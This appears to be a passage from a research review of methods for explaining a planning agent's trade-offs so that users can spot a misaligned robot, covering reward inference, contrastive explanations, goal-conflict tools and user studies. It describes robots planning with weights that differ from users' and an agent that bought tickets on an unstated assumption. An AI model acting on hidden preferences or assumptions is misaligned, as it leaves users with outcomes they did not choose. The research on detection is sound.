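In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of each of the several reward functions that may fit a language model's behaviour. They trained a model to produce less toxic text, compared its outputs with those of the original model, and narrowed down the possible reward functions over several rounds. Training the original model with the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training it with the true one. This is encouraging, but they were recovering a single objective they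 had chosen themselves. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features taken from a language model. If that assumption is wrong, more evidence could make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

An agent's reasons might seem to reveal more about its preferences than its decisions do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to choose between AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for their children. One adviser shared the participant's values and recommended the decision they favoured. Another recommended the same decision for different reasons, and another used the participant's values to argue for the opposite decision. Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared only their values, choosing it 40% of the time, compared with about 30% for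 the one that shared only their decision.

People apparently want more than agreement on a decision. But stated reasons are weak evidence of what an agent will do next. To create the advisers, Park and colleagues had a language model argue for each decision from each of the competing values, and it was able to make a clear case for every combination.

### Estimating the user's weights from a disagreement

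The same reasoning can run in the other direction, with the planner inferring the user's weights. Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, do this when a user rejects a planner's decision and proposes another. Their program looks for the smallest change to the planner's weights that would make the user's proposal at least as good:

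minimise the sum of |ŵᵢ − wᵢ|, subject to Q(user's action) ≥ Q(planner's action) and ŵᵢ ≥ 0

Here w is the planner's set of weights and ŵ is the estimate of the user's weights. Q is the expected total reward after an action, calculated with ŵ.

In one example, a company has two repair workers and three locations with faulty heating or cooling. The penalty for leaving a fault unrepaired is twice as high at location 1 as at the others, and the planner sends both workers there. The user proposes sending one of them to location 2. The planner's weights are all 1. The program lowers the weight on location 1's penalty to 0.68 and leaves the others almost unchanged. It can then report that the user seems to give this penalty about 70% of the importance the planner does, which may remind her that the penalty is higher at location 1.

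This method would give a misleading answer for the delivery robot. Suppose the robot has its original weights of 1, 10 and 1 and takes route A, but the user proposes C. The smallest change that makes C as good as A is to lower the weight on a minute from 1 to 0.6. The robot would tell her that she puts less weight on time than it does, when she actually puts more weight on private rooms. The new weights also don't explain her choice, because they make B the best route, with a total of 12 against 13 for both A and C.

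Also requiring C to be at least as good as B would lower the weight on a minute to 0.4. A room would then be worth 2.5 minutes and a collision 25 minutes, whereas the user values them at 4 and 10 minutes. More disagreements in other buildings would improve the estimate. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that a single action often isn't enough, especially when the user's weights are far from the planner's, and suggest several rounds of explanation and feedback. They present the repair example as a proof of concept and did not test the explanations on users.

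The method also treats every disagreement as a difference in weights. The user might have proposed location 2 because she thought the fault there was more likely to be real, or because she misjudged what would happen next. In a later paper on a search-and-rescue setting, *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024), the planner instead compares the expected results of its own policy with those of the user's alternative. Showing the user both sets of results would help to distinguish between these causes.

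## Explaining a plan by the alternatives it rejected

A planner can find alternatives itself, without waiting for the user to propose them, and show her what each would gain and lose compared with the plan it chose. Researchers call this a contrastive explanation. Sukkerd and colleagues outlined a version for planners with several objectives in a 2018 workshop paper, *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*. Their 2020 paper added a full method for choosing the alternatives and an experiment testing whether the explanations help people recognise a misaligned robot.

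### Finding the alternatives

The planner first chooses its plan in the usual way, by minimising a weighted sum of the objectives. For each objective, it then searches for a Pareto-optimal plan that does better on that objective. If there isn't one, it reports to the user that the objective already has its best possible value. If there is one, it reports the gain, the loss, and that the gain is not worth the loss.

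To find the alternative for objective i, the planner solves its original problem again with two changes. It sets an upper limit on objective i, below the value in the chosen plan, and it cuts that objective's weight to a small number:

minimise w′ᵢJᵢ(π) + (the sum of wⱼJⱼ(π) over all other objectives j), subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ θᵢ

Jᵢ(π) is the expected total for objective i under policy π, θᵢ is the limit and w′ᵢ is the reduced weight. The limit already guarantees the improvement, so the planner can focus on the other objectives. The reduced weight must be above zero to ensure that the plan is Pareto-optimal. Any plan that was at least as good on every objective and better on at least one would also meet the limit and have a lower weighted total, so the planner would have found it instead.

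The unknowns in the computation are the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state. The robot must leave each state as often as it enters it, except for the start, which it leaves one more time than it enters, and the goal, where it finishes. The total for each objective is a weighted sum of these counts, so the limit is a linear constraint.

The standard solution to such a problem can choose actions at random. Suppose the delivery robot takes route A and looks for a plan that crosses at most one private room on average. The best such plan by its own weights is to toss a coin between B, which crosses two, and C, which crosses none. Sukkerd and colleagues allow only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, because the robot will make the trip only once and a fixed route is easier to describe. They enforce this with yes-or-no variables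 that permit one action per state. A user who cares about averages over a year might prefer the coin toss, but the planner would never show it to her.

### The explanation for route A

The delivery robot chose route A with weights of 1 for a minute, 10 for a collision and 1 for a private room. No route is faster. For collisions, both B and C meet any limit from 0.1 up to A's 0.4, and the planner picks B because it is five minutes faster and these weights make the two extra rooms worth only 2 minutes. For rooms, suppose the limit is zero. Only C meets it. The robot's explanation would then read roughly as follows:

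> I plan to take route A. It should take 10 minutes, the shortest possible time, with 0.4 expected collisions, and be very intrusive at 3 locations. Route B would lower the expected collisions to 0.1 and be very intrusive at only 2 locations, but it would take 5 minutes longer than route A. Route C would also lower the expected collisions to 0.1 and would not be intrusive at all, but it would take 10 minutes longer than route A. I decided against both because, in either case, being safer and less intrusive is not worth the extra time.

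The user can check each verdict against her own preferences. To her, avoiding one room and 0.3 collisions is worth 7 minutes, more than the 5 minutes that route B adds, and she likes route C even better. She disagrees with both verdicts, so the robot's preferences differ from hers in a way that matters on this trip. Each verdict also narrows down the robot's weights. Rejecting B, for example, means that avoiding one room and 0.3 collisions is worth less than 5 minutes to the robot. Brown and colleagues use the same kind of condition in their alignment tests.

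The wording depends on the type of objective. For events such as collisions, the planner gives the expected number, and for standard measurements such as time, it gives the amount. For intrusiveness, the designers assign penalties to different kinds of area, and the planner compares routes by their total penalty. Sukkerd and colleagues leave this total out of the explanation because a user couldn't tell what an intrusiveness of 6 meant. The explanation instead gives the number of public, semi-private and private areas, and describes the robot as "non-intrusive", "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive" in them.

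Users can also use the counts to spot penalties they disagree with. If the penalty is 1 for a semi-private area and 2 for a private one, a route through two semi-private areas scores the same as a route through one private office. A user who considers the office far worse can see the difference in the counts but not in the total. This requires designers to label every location with its type of area and every stretch of corridor with its length and obstacles.

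### How large an improvement to demand

The alternatives the user sees depend on how strict the limits are. Suppose the robot looks for a route with just one fewer private room than A. Route B meets this limit and has a lower total than C, so B becomes the alternative for rooms as well as for collisions, and the user never sees C. She would still reject A, but she would think B was the best route, and her regret would be 3 minutes.

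For another user, who counts a collision as 1 minute instead of 10, route C is the best and B the worst. If B is the only alternative she sees, she will correctly judge it to be worse than A but wrongly conclude that A is the best route.

Sukkerd and colleagues warn about small improvements for another reason. An alternative almost identical to the chosen plan reveals little about the trade-off. But a very strict limit may be impossible to meet, so they suggest treating the limit as a target. The alternative must still improve on the chosen plan, but it incurs a penalty if it falls short of the target. If the target is no private rooms and the penalty is p per room, B's total is 16 + 2p and C's is 21 (ignoring the small weight on rooms), so the planner shows C only if p is above 2.5.

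So someone has to choose both the target and the penalty, and a poor choice can hide the plan the user would like best. The paper leaves this problem open, but suggests that the target could come from a user's question, such as what it would take to avoid private rooms altogether.

### Testing whether people notice a misaligned robot

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people for the experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded 7 who gave invalid answers. Each of the remaining 99 received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, to treat as their own preferences. They judged whether each of three routes proposed by a robot was the best available, and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. The study used 16 price lists with three building maps each, for 48 questions in total. In half of the questions the robot had planned with the participant's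 prices, and in the rest it had planned with different preferences and its route was not the best one.

All participants saw the robot's route on a map, along with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and used the price list to calculate what the route would cost. Half also saw explanations with one to three alternatives. The others had to find any better route on the map themselves.

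Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1), and misalignment multiplied them by 0.36 (0.19 to 0.70). The paper says that people with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds are different from probability. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so a probability of 80% gives odds of 4. SoS-VO's project summary, *Spotlight on Lablet Research #10*, correctly describes the result in terms of odds.

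The probabilities follow from the statistical model in the paper. If p is the probability that a typical participant answers a typical question correctly, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.75 + 1.34E − 1.01M

E is 1 if the participant has explanations and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if the robot is misaligned and 0 otherwise. When both are 0, the odds are e^0.75, or about 2.1, which gives a probability of 68%. The probabilities for the other cases are calculated the same way.

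| | Robot's preferences match | Robot's preferences differ |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68% | 44% |
| With explanations | 89% | 75% |

Explanations therefore made a correct answer about 1.3 times as likely when the robot was aligned and 1.7 times as likely when it was misaligned, which is still a large improvement. The model assumes that explanations multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in both situations. There was no significant departure from this assumption, but 297 answers are too few to rule out a moderate one.

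Without explanations, people accepted the robot's route an estimated 68% of the time when it was the best one and 56% of the time when it wasn't, so they did slightly worse than chance when the robot was misaligned. With explanations, the figures were 89% and 25%. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021), a set of slides about the project, describes the tendency to agree with an unexplained robot as potential overtrust. Another, simpler cause may be that people search a complicated map for a better route and don't find one, which gives them a reason to accept the robot's route whether or not they trust the robot.

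Without explanations, people's confidence averaged about 2.8 out of 4 whether or not the robot was aligned, so it did not help them detect misalignment. Explanations raised their confidence by 0.42, which was reasonable given how much more often they were right.

In practice, misaligned plans may be much less common than in the experiment. If only one plan in ten were misaligned and people judged as accurately as these participants, 57% of the plans that users with explanations rejected would be the best ones for them. Without explanations, the figure would be 87%. How serious these mistakes are would depend on the regret, which the study didn't report. It counted accepting a route that costs $1 more than the best one as the same error as accepting one that costs $100 more.

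### Preferences from a price list

The price lists spared participants the hardest part of a user's work, which is deciding how much something like a private room is worth. A real user has no such list. The experiment therefore shows that explanations help people apply preferences they already have in numerical form. The participants were also unusually well prepared, since each had completed more than 50,000 tasks on the website and passed a test on using price lists.

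Explanations could help real users in a way that the experiment couldn't measure. A user who can't say how much privacy is worth to her may still know, when she compares routes A and C, that she would rather wait ten minutes than send a robot through three private rooms. Zhang and colleagues' results with simulated travellers suggest that such comparisons can reveal trade-offs that questions about one attribute miss. But a user whose preferences are still forming is also easier to influence than one who knows how much each objective is worth to her and can calculate the trade-offs.

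The price lists were also weighted sums, although the method doesn't need the user's preferences to take that form. In the earlier example of routes P, Q and R, no weighted sum selects Q. If the robot plans to take P and looks for an alternative with half as much intrusion, Q and R both qualify. The robot offers Q because it is faster and the weight on intrusion has been cut to nearly zero for this search. The user who judges a route by its worse problem would see the route she wants, even though the robot could never have chosen it as its own plan.

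### Whether the verdict adds anything

Each comparison ends by stating that the gain is not worth the loss. This statement only reflects the planner's weights, but it sounds like a fact about the routes, so a user who isn't sure what she wants might defer to it.

Participants in the experiment accepted far fewer misaligned routes with explanations than without, so they didn't defer to the verdicts. But they could check each verdict with arithmetic. The experiment also can't show whether the verdicts helped, because it compared people who saw both alternatives and verdicts with people who saw neither. A plain table of the three routes might have worked just as well, and a third group shown only that table would have settled the question.

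Evidence from other systems gives some reason for caution. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In the main experiment, 104 people read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. Each person received either full explanations of what the system did, contrastive ones or none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations, 3.0 with full ones and 3.3 with none. For the drone, the medians were 3.7, 3.2 and 3.5. Neither group that received explanations differed significantly from the group that received none. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident than people given none that the system had done the right thing.

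Winikoff describes the systems in the study as trustworthy, so greater trust in them was appropriate. The study doesn't show whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in a system that made the wrong trade-off. It is more useful here to measure whether people can tell good plans from bad ones, as Sukkerd and colleagues did, than to measure trust.

The planner could make its verdict more informative by including its weights. The delivery robot could add that it counts a private room as one minute, which the user could compare with her own value of four minutes. Research on agents trained with rewards supports this. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) found that people identified an agent's preferences better when they saw both the outcomes of actions it didn't take and the rewards it expected than when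 they saw only one of these.

### Alternatives the user has in mind

A contrastive explanation may also answer a question the user didn't have. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, the robot explained why it flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. Participants preferred the full explanation, possibly because they had never expected the robot to toss the pancake. The contrastive explanation left out the more basic reason that the pancake was ready to flip.

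The delivery robot's user might likewise wonder why it doesn't cut through the courtyard, while the robot's explanation covers routes B and C. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method that lets the user name the alternative. When she asks why the plan includes one action rather than another, the planner adds her alternative as a constraint, solves the problem again and compares the two plans. She can keep asking until she is satisfied, and may improve the plan along the way. In a study of three small planning problems, the vast majority of people's questions about plans were contrastive in this way.

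Garlan's slides describe a similar extension of the trade-off method. For example, a user could ask why the robot doesn't wait until somebody moves an obstacle, and the robot would plan a trip on which it waits, then report the consequences. If her request were impossible, the robot would find the plan that came closest to it. The slides include a design for testing this with the same price-list task.

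A user can ask only about routes she has thought of, and people in the experiment who had to search the map themselves often failed to find the better route. The planner can find routes that wouldn't have occurred to her, so it makes sense for it to offer its own alternatives first and then answer her questions.

### More than three objectives

With three objectives, the user has at most three alternatives to consider. A planner with 12 objectives could produce 12 alternatives, each of which might change the values of all 12 objectives, so the user would have to compare up to 144 changes.

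One solution is to shorten each comparison. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that breaks an agent's reward into meaningful parts and reports only the critical reasons for and against an action. Leaving out the other reasons is risky when the aim is to reveal misalignment. If the planner uses its own weights to decide which reasons are critical, it will tend to omit the objectives it undervalues, which may be the ones the user needs to hear about.

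Another solution is to summarise the whole range of plans. *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems* (2023) uses machine learning to do this, because realistic systems have so many possible plans that people can't see how their stated priorities affect the result. In an example from Garlan's slides, a program sorts a robot's possible plans into groups such as "the balanced", "the fast" and "the intrusiveness-avoidant", then builds a decision tree to pick out the choices that matter most, such as whether to visit a particular location. A user could choose a group first and then compare the plans within it.

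Contrastive explanations aren't always easier to use, even when they are shorter than complete ones. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked people to predict an agent's next move in a maze. A complete explanation gave the agent's rule for every position. A contrastive one described only where the agent departed from a simpler rule that participants had memorised. Participants generally did better with the complete explanation when it was the same length as the contrastive one or shorter, and no worse when it was longer.

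The likely reason is that people had to recall the other rule while reading, which took extra effort. The delivery robot's user has less to remember because she sees the figures for both routes. Her task is also different, since she has to judge one plan, not predict the robot's moves. The maze results are therefore weak evidence against the trade-off method as it stands, but they suggest that a planner shouldn't save space by giving only the differences from a plan the user has to remember.

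### Objectives the planner doesn't have

An explanation can't include an objective that is missing from the cost function. If the engineers forgot private rooms, as in the earlier example, the robot still takes route A and can offer B as a way to reduce collisions. But it will never offer C, because C has the same number of collisions as B and takes five minutes longer. The explanation would be accurate, but the user would learn nothing about the rooms unless she noticed them on the map.

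An explanation that looks complete could even make things worse, because a user who reads careful comparisons of time and collisions may assume that the robot has considered everything important. The robot and the price lists always covered the same three objectives, so the experiment couldn't detect this effect.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot instead tells people which features of a task its reward function doesn't properly specify, then asks them to demonstrate what they want. The study uses a real robot arm to test whether people give more useful demonstrations after this explanation than after watching the robot act on its current reward function or after a request with no context. This approach could help if the delivery robot records which rooms are private but has no clear weight for them. It would be harder to apply to something the robot doesn't represent at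 all, such as a meeting that its wheel noise would disturb.

### Using explanations to set weights

An explanation can reveal a mismatch, but the user still has to fix it. *What Impact do my Preferences Have?* (Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson) presents OBJUST, a tool that uses contrastive explanations to help users set the weights. The user moves sliders to say how much more important one objective is than another, and the program converts these comparisons into weights. It then draws the best route for those weights on a map, next to the routes that are best for each objective alone. It lists the costs of each route and gives a short written reason for the choice. A user who doesn't like the result can adjust the sliders and try again.

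This choice of alternatives is simpler than the one in the original method, but it shows only extremes. With routes P, Q and R, OBJUST would display P as the fastest and R as the least intrusive. It would never display Q, no matter how the user set the sliders, because OBJUST also relies on a weighted sum.

The weights also don't transfer well from one map to another. OBJUST divides a route's value on each objective by the lowest value any route achieves on it. If the safest route has one collision, a route with two counts as twice as bad, but if the safest route has ten, a route with eleven counts as only 10% worse. The same slider settings therefore make one extra collision count differently in each building, and the user would need to check the results again. The calculation also fails when the lowest value is zero, as it is for private rooms on route C.

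Wohlrab and colleagues first asked seven people to use pen and paper to work out the best routes for different weights. None could explain satisfactorily why a route was best unless only one objective counted. Seven people, including four from the first group, later tried OBJUST on maps with 6 and 37 locations while thinking aloud. Their explanations improved with each task, and all seven strongly agreed that the tool let them accomplish their tasks.

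All seven participants found it helpful to see the best route and compare it with other routes, and all named the list of costs among their favourite features. Only four found the written contrastive explanation helpful, and two found it unhelpful. With so few participants this is only a hint, but it fits the suspicion that most of the benefit in the larger experiment came from seeing the alternatives rather than reading the explanations.

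Wohlrab and colleagues call their evaluation a pilot study. It had no control group, most participants had technical experience, and nobody checked whether participants' final weights matched what they wanted. The tool was designed around three objectives, and the researchers note that it would need ways to hide information if there were many more.

An earlier experiment did measure how accurately people can express a trade-off with such controls. Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, gave 24 people written commands for a robot, such as to take a quick and safe path. They expressed each command by mixing colours on a palette, moving sliders or pointing at a triangle. Accuracy was at least 90% with all three methods, and people found the palette and sliders easier to use than the triangle.

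That figure is less impressive than it sounds because it measures the angle between the intended and chosen mixtures. Someone who was supposed to give speed and safety 50% each but set them to 70% and 30% would still score 93%. On many maps, that difference would change the route. The commands also told participants which objectives to favour, so the study did not test how well people can use sliders to express their own trade-offs.

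## Showing conflicts between goals and the choices an agent did not take

A user who can't say how much speed she would give up for privacy may still know what she wants from a trip, such as arriving within 15 minutes or staying out of private rooms. Some planning software can show her which of these wishes conflict, and some can produce another plan that satisfies one of them. The trade-off explanations of Sukkerd and colleagues don't require her to ask for anything, but they compare plans only on objectives the planner already has.

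### Wishes that conflict

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes a tool for people who haven't settled their preferences. The user lists properties that a plan either has or lacks and marks some as required, and the tool finds a plan that has those. If she asks why the plan lacks another property, the tool shows which properties she would have to give up to get it.

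The answers come from minimal unsolvable subsets of her list. These are groups of properties that no plan can have together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest possible. Suppose the delivery robot's user lists four properties:

- arriving within 12 minutes (route A)
- arriving within 15 minutes (routes A and B)
- at most 0.1 expected collisions (routes B and C)
- entering no private rooms (route C)

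No route combines the 12-minute limit with few collisions, and none combines avoiding private rooms with either time limit. These three pairs are the minimal conflicts. Any larger group of goals that can't be met together contains one of these pairs, so the program doesn't need to list it. If the robot plans to take route A and she asks why it enters private rooms, the answer is that each time limit conflicts with avoiding them, so she would have to drop both limits to keep the robot out.

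Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, also compute corrections, which are minimal groups of properties that she could drop to make the rest possible. A correction must include at least one property from every conflict. The robot's user has three:

| Properties she drops | Properties she keeps | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 12-minute limit, 15-minute limit | Few collisions, no private rooms | C |
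| 12-minute limit, no private rooms | 15-minute limit, few collisions | B |
| Few collisions, no private rooms | 12-minute limit, 15-minute limit | A |

The corrections lead the program to the three Pareto-optimal routes without any weights. The user can also reach a plan that no weighted sum selects. Of the earlier routes P, Q and R, only Q takes at most 16 minutes and scores at most 5 for intrusion.

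But the answers don't show by how much a route exceeds a limit. Route C takes 20 minutes, and the conflicts would be the same if it took 15 and a half. In that case, the user might give up on privacy because of a limit she would happily extend by 30 seconds. To find out, she would have to add a 16-minute limit to her list and ask again.

Conflicts among more than two properties are hard to find by hand. In an example from Eifler and Hoffmann, two trucks with little fuel deliver five packages, and the user lists 11 properties. One of the ten conflicts involves four of them: taking one package to the orange house, taking another to the packing station, using the same truck for two particular packages, and sending the blue truck to the café. A plan can satisfy any three of these, so someone who checked the properties in pairs would miss the conflict.

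### Whether the answers lead to better plans

*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested these explanations on three tasks: organising a family's afternoon, delivering packages and collecting data with a Mars rover. Each task had 100 participants, half of whom could ask why a plan lacked a property. Every property was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus of up to £2.50 for high-scoring plans.

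People who received explanations did significantly better throughout the 30 minutes of the family task, and from about 15 minutes onwards in the delivery task. In the rover task, the two groups did not differ significantly and finished almost level. That task had 102 conflicts, while the others had 25 and 37. Participants who had already used the tool seemed to benefit more from explanations in the rover task, but the groups were small and the differences were rarely significant.

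The explanation group's advantage may be partly due to how the researchers chose the participants. They excluded people in that group who never asked a question, but had no equivalent test for the other group. This could have made the explanation group more diligent on average.

The points also determined participants' preferences, as the price lists did in Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment. The planner made no trade-offs of its own for participants to detect, because it looked only for plans with the properties they required. The study is therefore evidence that people can steer a planner better when they know which goals conflict, but it doesn't test whether they notice when a planner makes the wrong trade-off.

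Fouilhé and colleagues later put a language model between the user and the planner. Suppose the current plan includes taking the children to a sports match, and a parent asks how to find time to cook dinner. The language model turns the question into a formal query, the planning software finds that the two activities conflict, and the language model replies that the parent would have to drop the match. The planning software determines what is possible, but neither it nor the language model has information about how much the parent values each activity.

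In a study with 131 people, one group used this interface and the other chose from a fixed list of questions. Both had 15 minutes to plan a family afternoon with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. The average scores were 20.8 with the language model and 20.5 without it, out of a possible 27, and the difference was not significant. But people rated the language-model interface as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. Users' satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether such an interface improves their plans. (There was no group without explanations, and the language model was GPT-4.1-mini, which is now old.)

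Participants in a pilot study struggled to think of questions, so the researchers had the language model suggest some. These suggestions made up 62% of the questions people asked in the main study. One popular suggestion was to ask whether the plan could meet any other goals without giving up the current ones. The answer can reveal a goal that could be added, but not that the user would prefer to give up the match for dinner and a trip to the shops.

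The language model classified 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't check whether its summaries of the conflicts were accurate, and a user can't easily check 224 conflicts herself. They also switched off the feature that lets users add goals in their own words, so that everyone would have the same task. That feature might be the most valuable one for a real user, because she could add a goal that the designers had forgotten, provided that the planner's model of the world can represent it.

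### Demanding a different choice

A user who objects to one step in a plan can ask for a plan without it. The method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, described earlier, adds this request to the planning problem as a constraint.

The paper's main example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, put two pallets on shelves. The original plan takes 20 minutes and has Jerry move both pallets. The user sees that Tom passes the second pallet early on and asks why Tom doesn't load it. The program changes the problem so that this action sets a marker, and adds the marker to the planner's goals. Every solution to the changed problem must include the action and is also valid for the original problem. The new plan takes 23.5 minutes. The user sees both plans side by side, with the differences in colour.

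This method can help even when an objective is missing from the cost function. If the delivery robot's engineers forgot about private rooms, a user who notices the rooms on route A can forbid them, along with any on route B, and the planner will have to take route C. She doesn't need to know any weights, but she and the planner must share a vocabulary, because she can forbid a room only if the planner's model contains it.

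The planner may satisfy a request without doing what the user intended. In another example, a user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4. The new plan takes 23 minutes, and in it Tom sets up the shelf, but nobody uses it and the robots work much as before. A stricter version of the method, which requires the action to contribute to a goal, produces a plan that takes 29 minutes. A user who saw only the 23-minute plan would think that her idea adds 3 minutes, when putting the shelf to use adds 9.

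The comparison also depends on how well the planner searches. The researchers gave a planner 840 problems with randomly generated constraints, and it failed to solve 86 of them in the time allowed. Adding a constraint sometimes led to a better plan, in one case a third shorter. A constraint can't improve on the best plan, so these improvements show that the original search was poor, not that the planner's preferences differ from the user's. The opposite error is harder to spot. If the planner searches badly after the user's request, she may reject a good idea because its plan looks worse than it needs to be.

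Twenty people tried the method on the warehouse problem. All of them could ask questions and see the new plan next to the old one, but only half had the differences shown in colour and the costs highlighted. Median satisfaction in that half was 4 out of 5, compared with 3 in the other half. The study therefore tested the display more than the method, and it didn't measure whether anyone found a plan that suited them better. The reported p-value, about 0.0000001, seems to have been calculated as if each person's answers came from different people.

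Several participants wanted to know the reason for a difference as well as what it was. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) examined this distinction. Suppose a user asks why a delivery uses truck 1 instead of truck 2. The difference is that truck 2 would take a longer route, and the reason is a weight limit on a bridge. A program can find such reasons by removing conditions from the problem until both plans cost the same.

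Krarup and colleagues asked 20 people to explain why adding a constraint made a plan worse or impossible. Of their 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and the rest only described the difference. But 48 of the 265 reasons the researchers extracted from the explanations had no effect on the difference. For example, some people wrongly blamed the time a satellite needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although it could do this while doing other things.

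Once the user knows the cause, she can check whether the weight limit still applies before deciding if using truck 2 is worth the longer journey.

### Choices the user never thought about

Users will ask these questions only if they suspect that something could have been different. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) describes a teacher who does not suspect this. The teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children aged 7 to 9 and 6 adults, checks the agent's answer against the aquarium's website and the school's budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. On arrival, the school has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state.

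The price was a correct answer to the question as the teacher asked it, and the agent's mistake was about a fact rather than a trade-off. But an agent can make an unstated assumption about preferences in the same way, such as that a traveller would rather pay more than change planes.

An Agentic Path Map shows the choices an agent could have made and the result of each. It appears after the agent has done its work, so the agent doesn't have to interrupt the user with a question about every assumption. Agents that show the user plans in order to correct a request need her attention before planning starts. In the aquarium example, the map would have to appear between finding the price and paying it.

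Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea with 48 people who knew some statistics. They used data analysis because experts can reasonably analyse the same data differently and reach different results. The two questions were whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and whether larger groups of capuchin monkeys are more likely to win fights. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from negative to positive.

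Each participant saw a single analysis for one question and either three or nine for the other. The single analysis always gave the lowest or highest of the nine results. The display of several analyses had a column for each analysis and a row for each possible choice, such as adjusting for gender. Participants stated what they believed before and after seeing the results. The study measured over-reliance by the weight of advice:

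(final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 7 has a weight of 0.7.

When people saw several analyses, they gave the extreme results 0.28 less weight (interval 0.15 to 0.41), and their final beliefs were closer to the median of the nine. The researchers preregistered both predictions but later decided to exclude weights below −0.5 or above 1.5. Seeing several analyses hardly changed how uncertain people said they were.

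The study also asked participants what they would try next. Only six named a specific alternative, such as a different statistical model. Another ten wanted to change the model or the variables but didn't say how. The participants had some training in statistics, so a teacher buying tickets would probably find it at least as hard to guess which assumptions an agent had made.

People spent over two minutes longer on the display with several analyses and, on nine-point scales, rated the task 0.67 points more complex and the presentation 0.41 points more demanding. They may also have put slightly more effort into learning, but that difference was only 0.18 points and could be due to chance. About two thirds preferred the display with several analyses.

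The registered plan did not include comparing three analyses with nine. People who saw nine relied a little less on extreme results, found the task a little harder, and reported putting slightly less effort into learning. The uncertainty range for each of these differences includes zero. Three may be a sensible compromise, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest, but the study was too small to show this.

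The map may also help less in practice, because the single analysis in the experiment was always an extreme one, and an agent that gave a typical result would mislead people less. Participants also scored better by staying away from the extremes, which isn't what the teacher needs. If the children come from another state, the non-resident price is the right one even if it is the highest on the map. A better test for this purpose would give each participant a private fact or preference and measure how often they picked the option that suited it.

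### Habits of a trained policy

A user can't examine a trained neural network step by step as she can a written plan, because the network has no list of conditions behind each action. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) looks for the patterns of behaviour that produce the network's trade-offs. It studies policies that keep a separate total for each objective and adjust to the weights a user gives them.

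One method is to record a policy's behaviour at particular weights, cut the recordings into pieces of 20 time steps and group similar pieces with a program. One copy of the policy is then trained on all the recordings, and each of the other copies is trained with one group left out. If leaving out a group raises one objective and lowers another, the behaviour in that group probably helps to set the balance between the two objectives.

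One experiment used a simulated two-legged robot and gave equal weight to speed and saving energy. The table shows the totals for each copy. Higher totals are better.

| Behaviour left out of training | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Short, slow hops | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Long strides, first group | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Long strides, second group | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Without the short hops, the robot was 34% faster and saved 15% less energy, so the policy seems to save energy with them. Leaving out the second group of long strides made the robot slower and saved more energy, as expected. But leaving out the first group made it 24% faster, which is odd if long strides make it fast. The description of the habits is therefore incomplete at best.

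The results also describe the copies rather than the original policy. The original scored 1,975 on speed, while the copy trained on everything scored 1,781. When speed had a weight of 0.75, leaving out any one group changed each total by less than 5%, so the method explained very little.

Nobody has tested these explanations on users. Rajapakse and colleagues checked them by watching typical clips from each group themselves. Such clips could help someone who sets equal weights without knowing what they mean in practice. They might also reveal a missing objective, for example if a user saw a delivery robot cutting through private offices. But a clip from the middle of a group shows common behaviour, so the user could easily miss something the robot does once a week.

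### What the user must already suspect

The methods differ most in how much the user has to work out before they can help.

| Method | What the user must provide | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflicts | A list of properties she cares about | That the plan gives up a property she wants for one she values less | Properties she didn't list, and how far a plan falls short |
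| Added constraints | A particular choice to question | A better plan by her own standards, even if the planner has no objective for what she values | Alternatives she hasn't thought of |
| Agentic Path Maps | Nothing in advance, but she must recognise what suits her | Assumptions she didn't know the agent had made | Choices that the map leaves out |
| TREX | Weights for the objectives | Habits behind a trade-off | Rare behaviour, and effects on objectives without a separate total |

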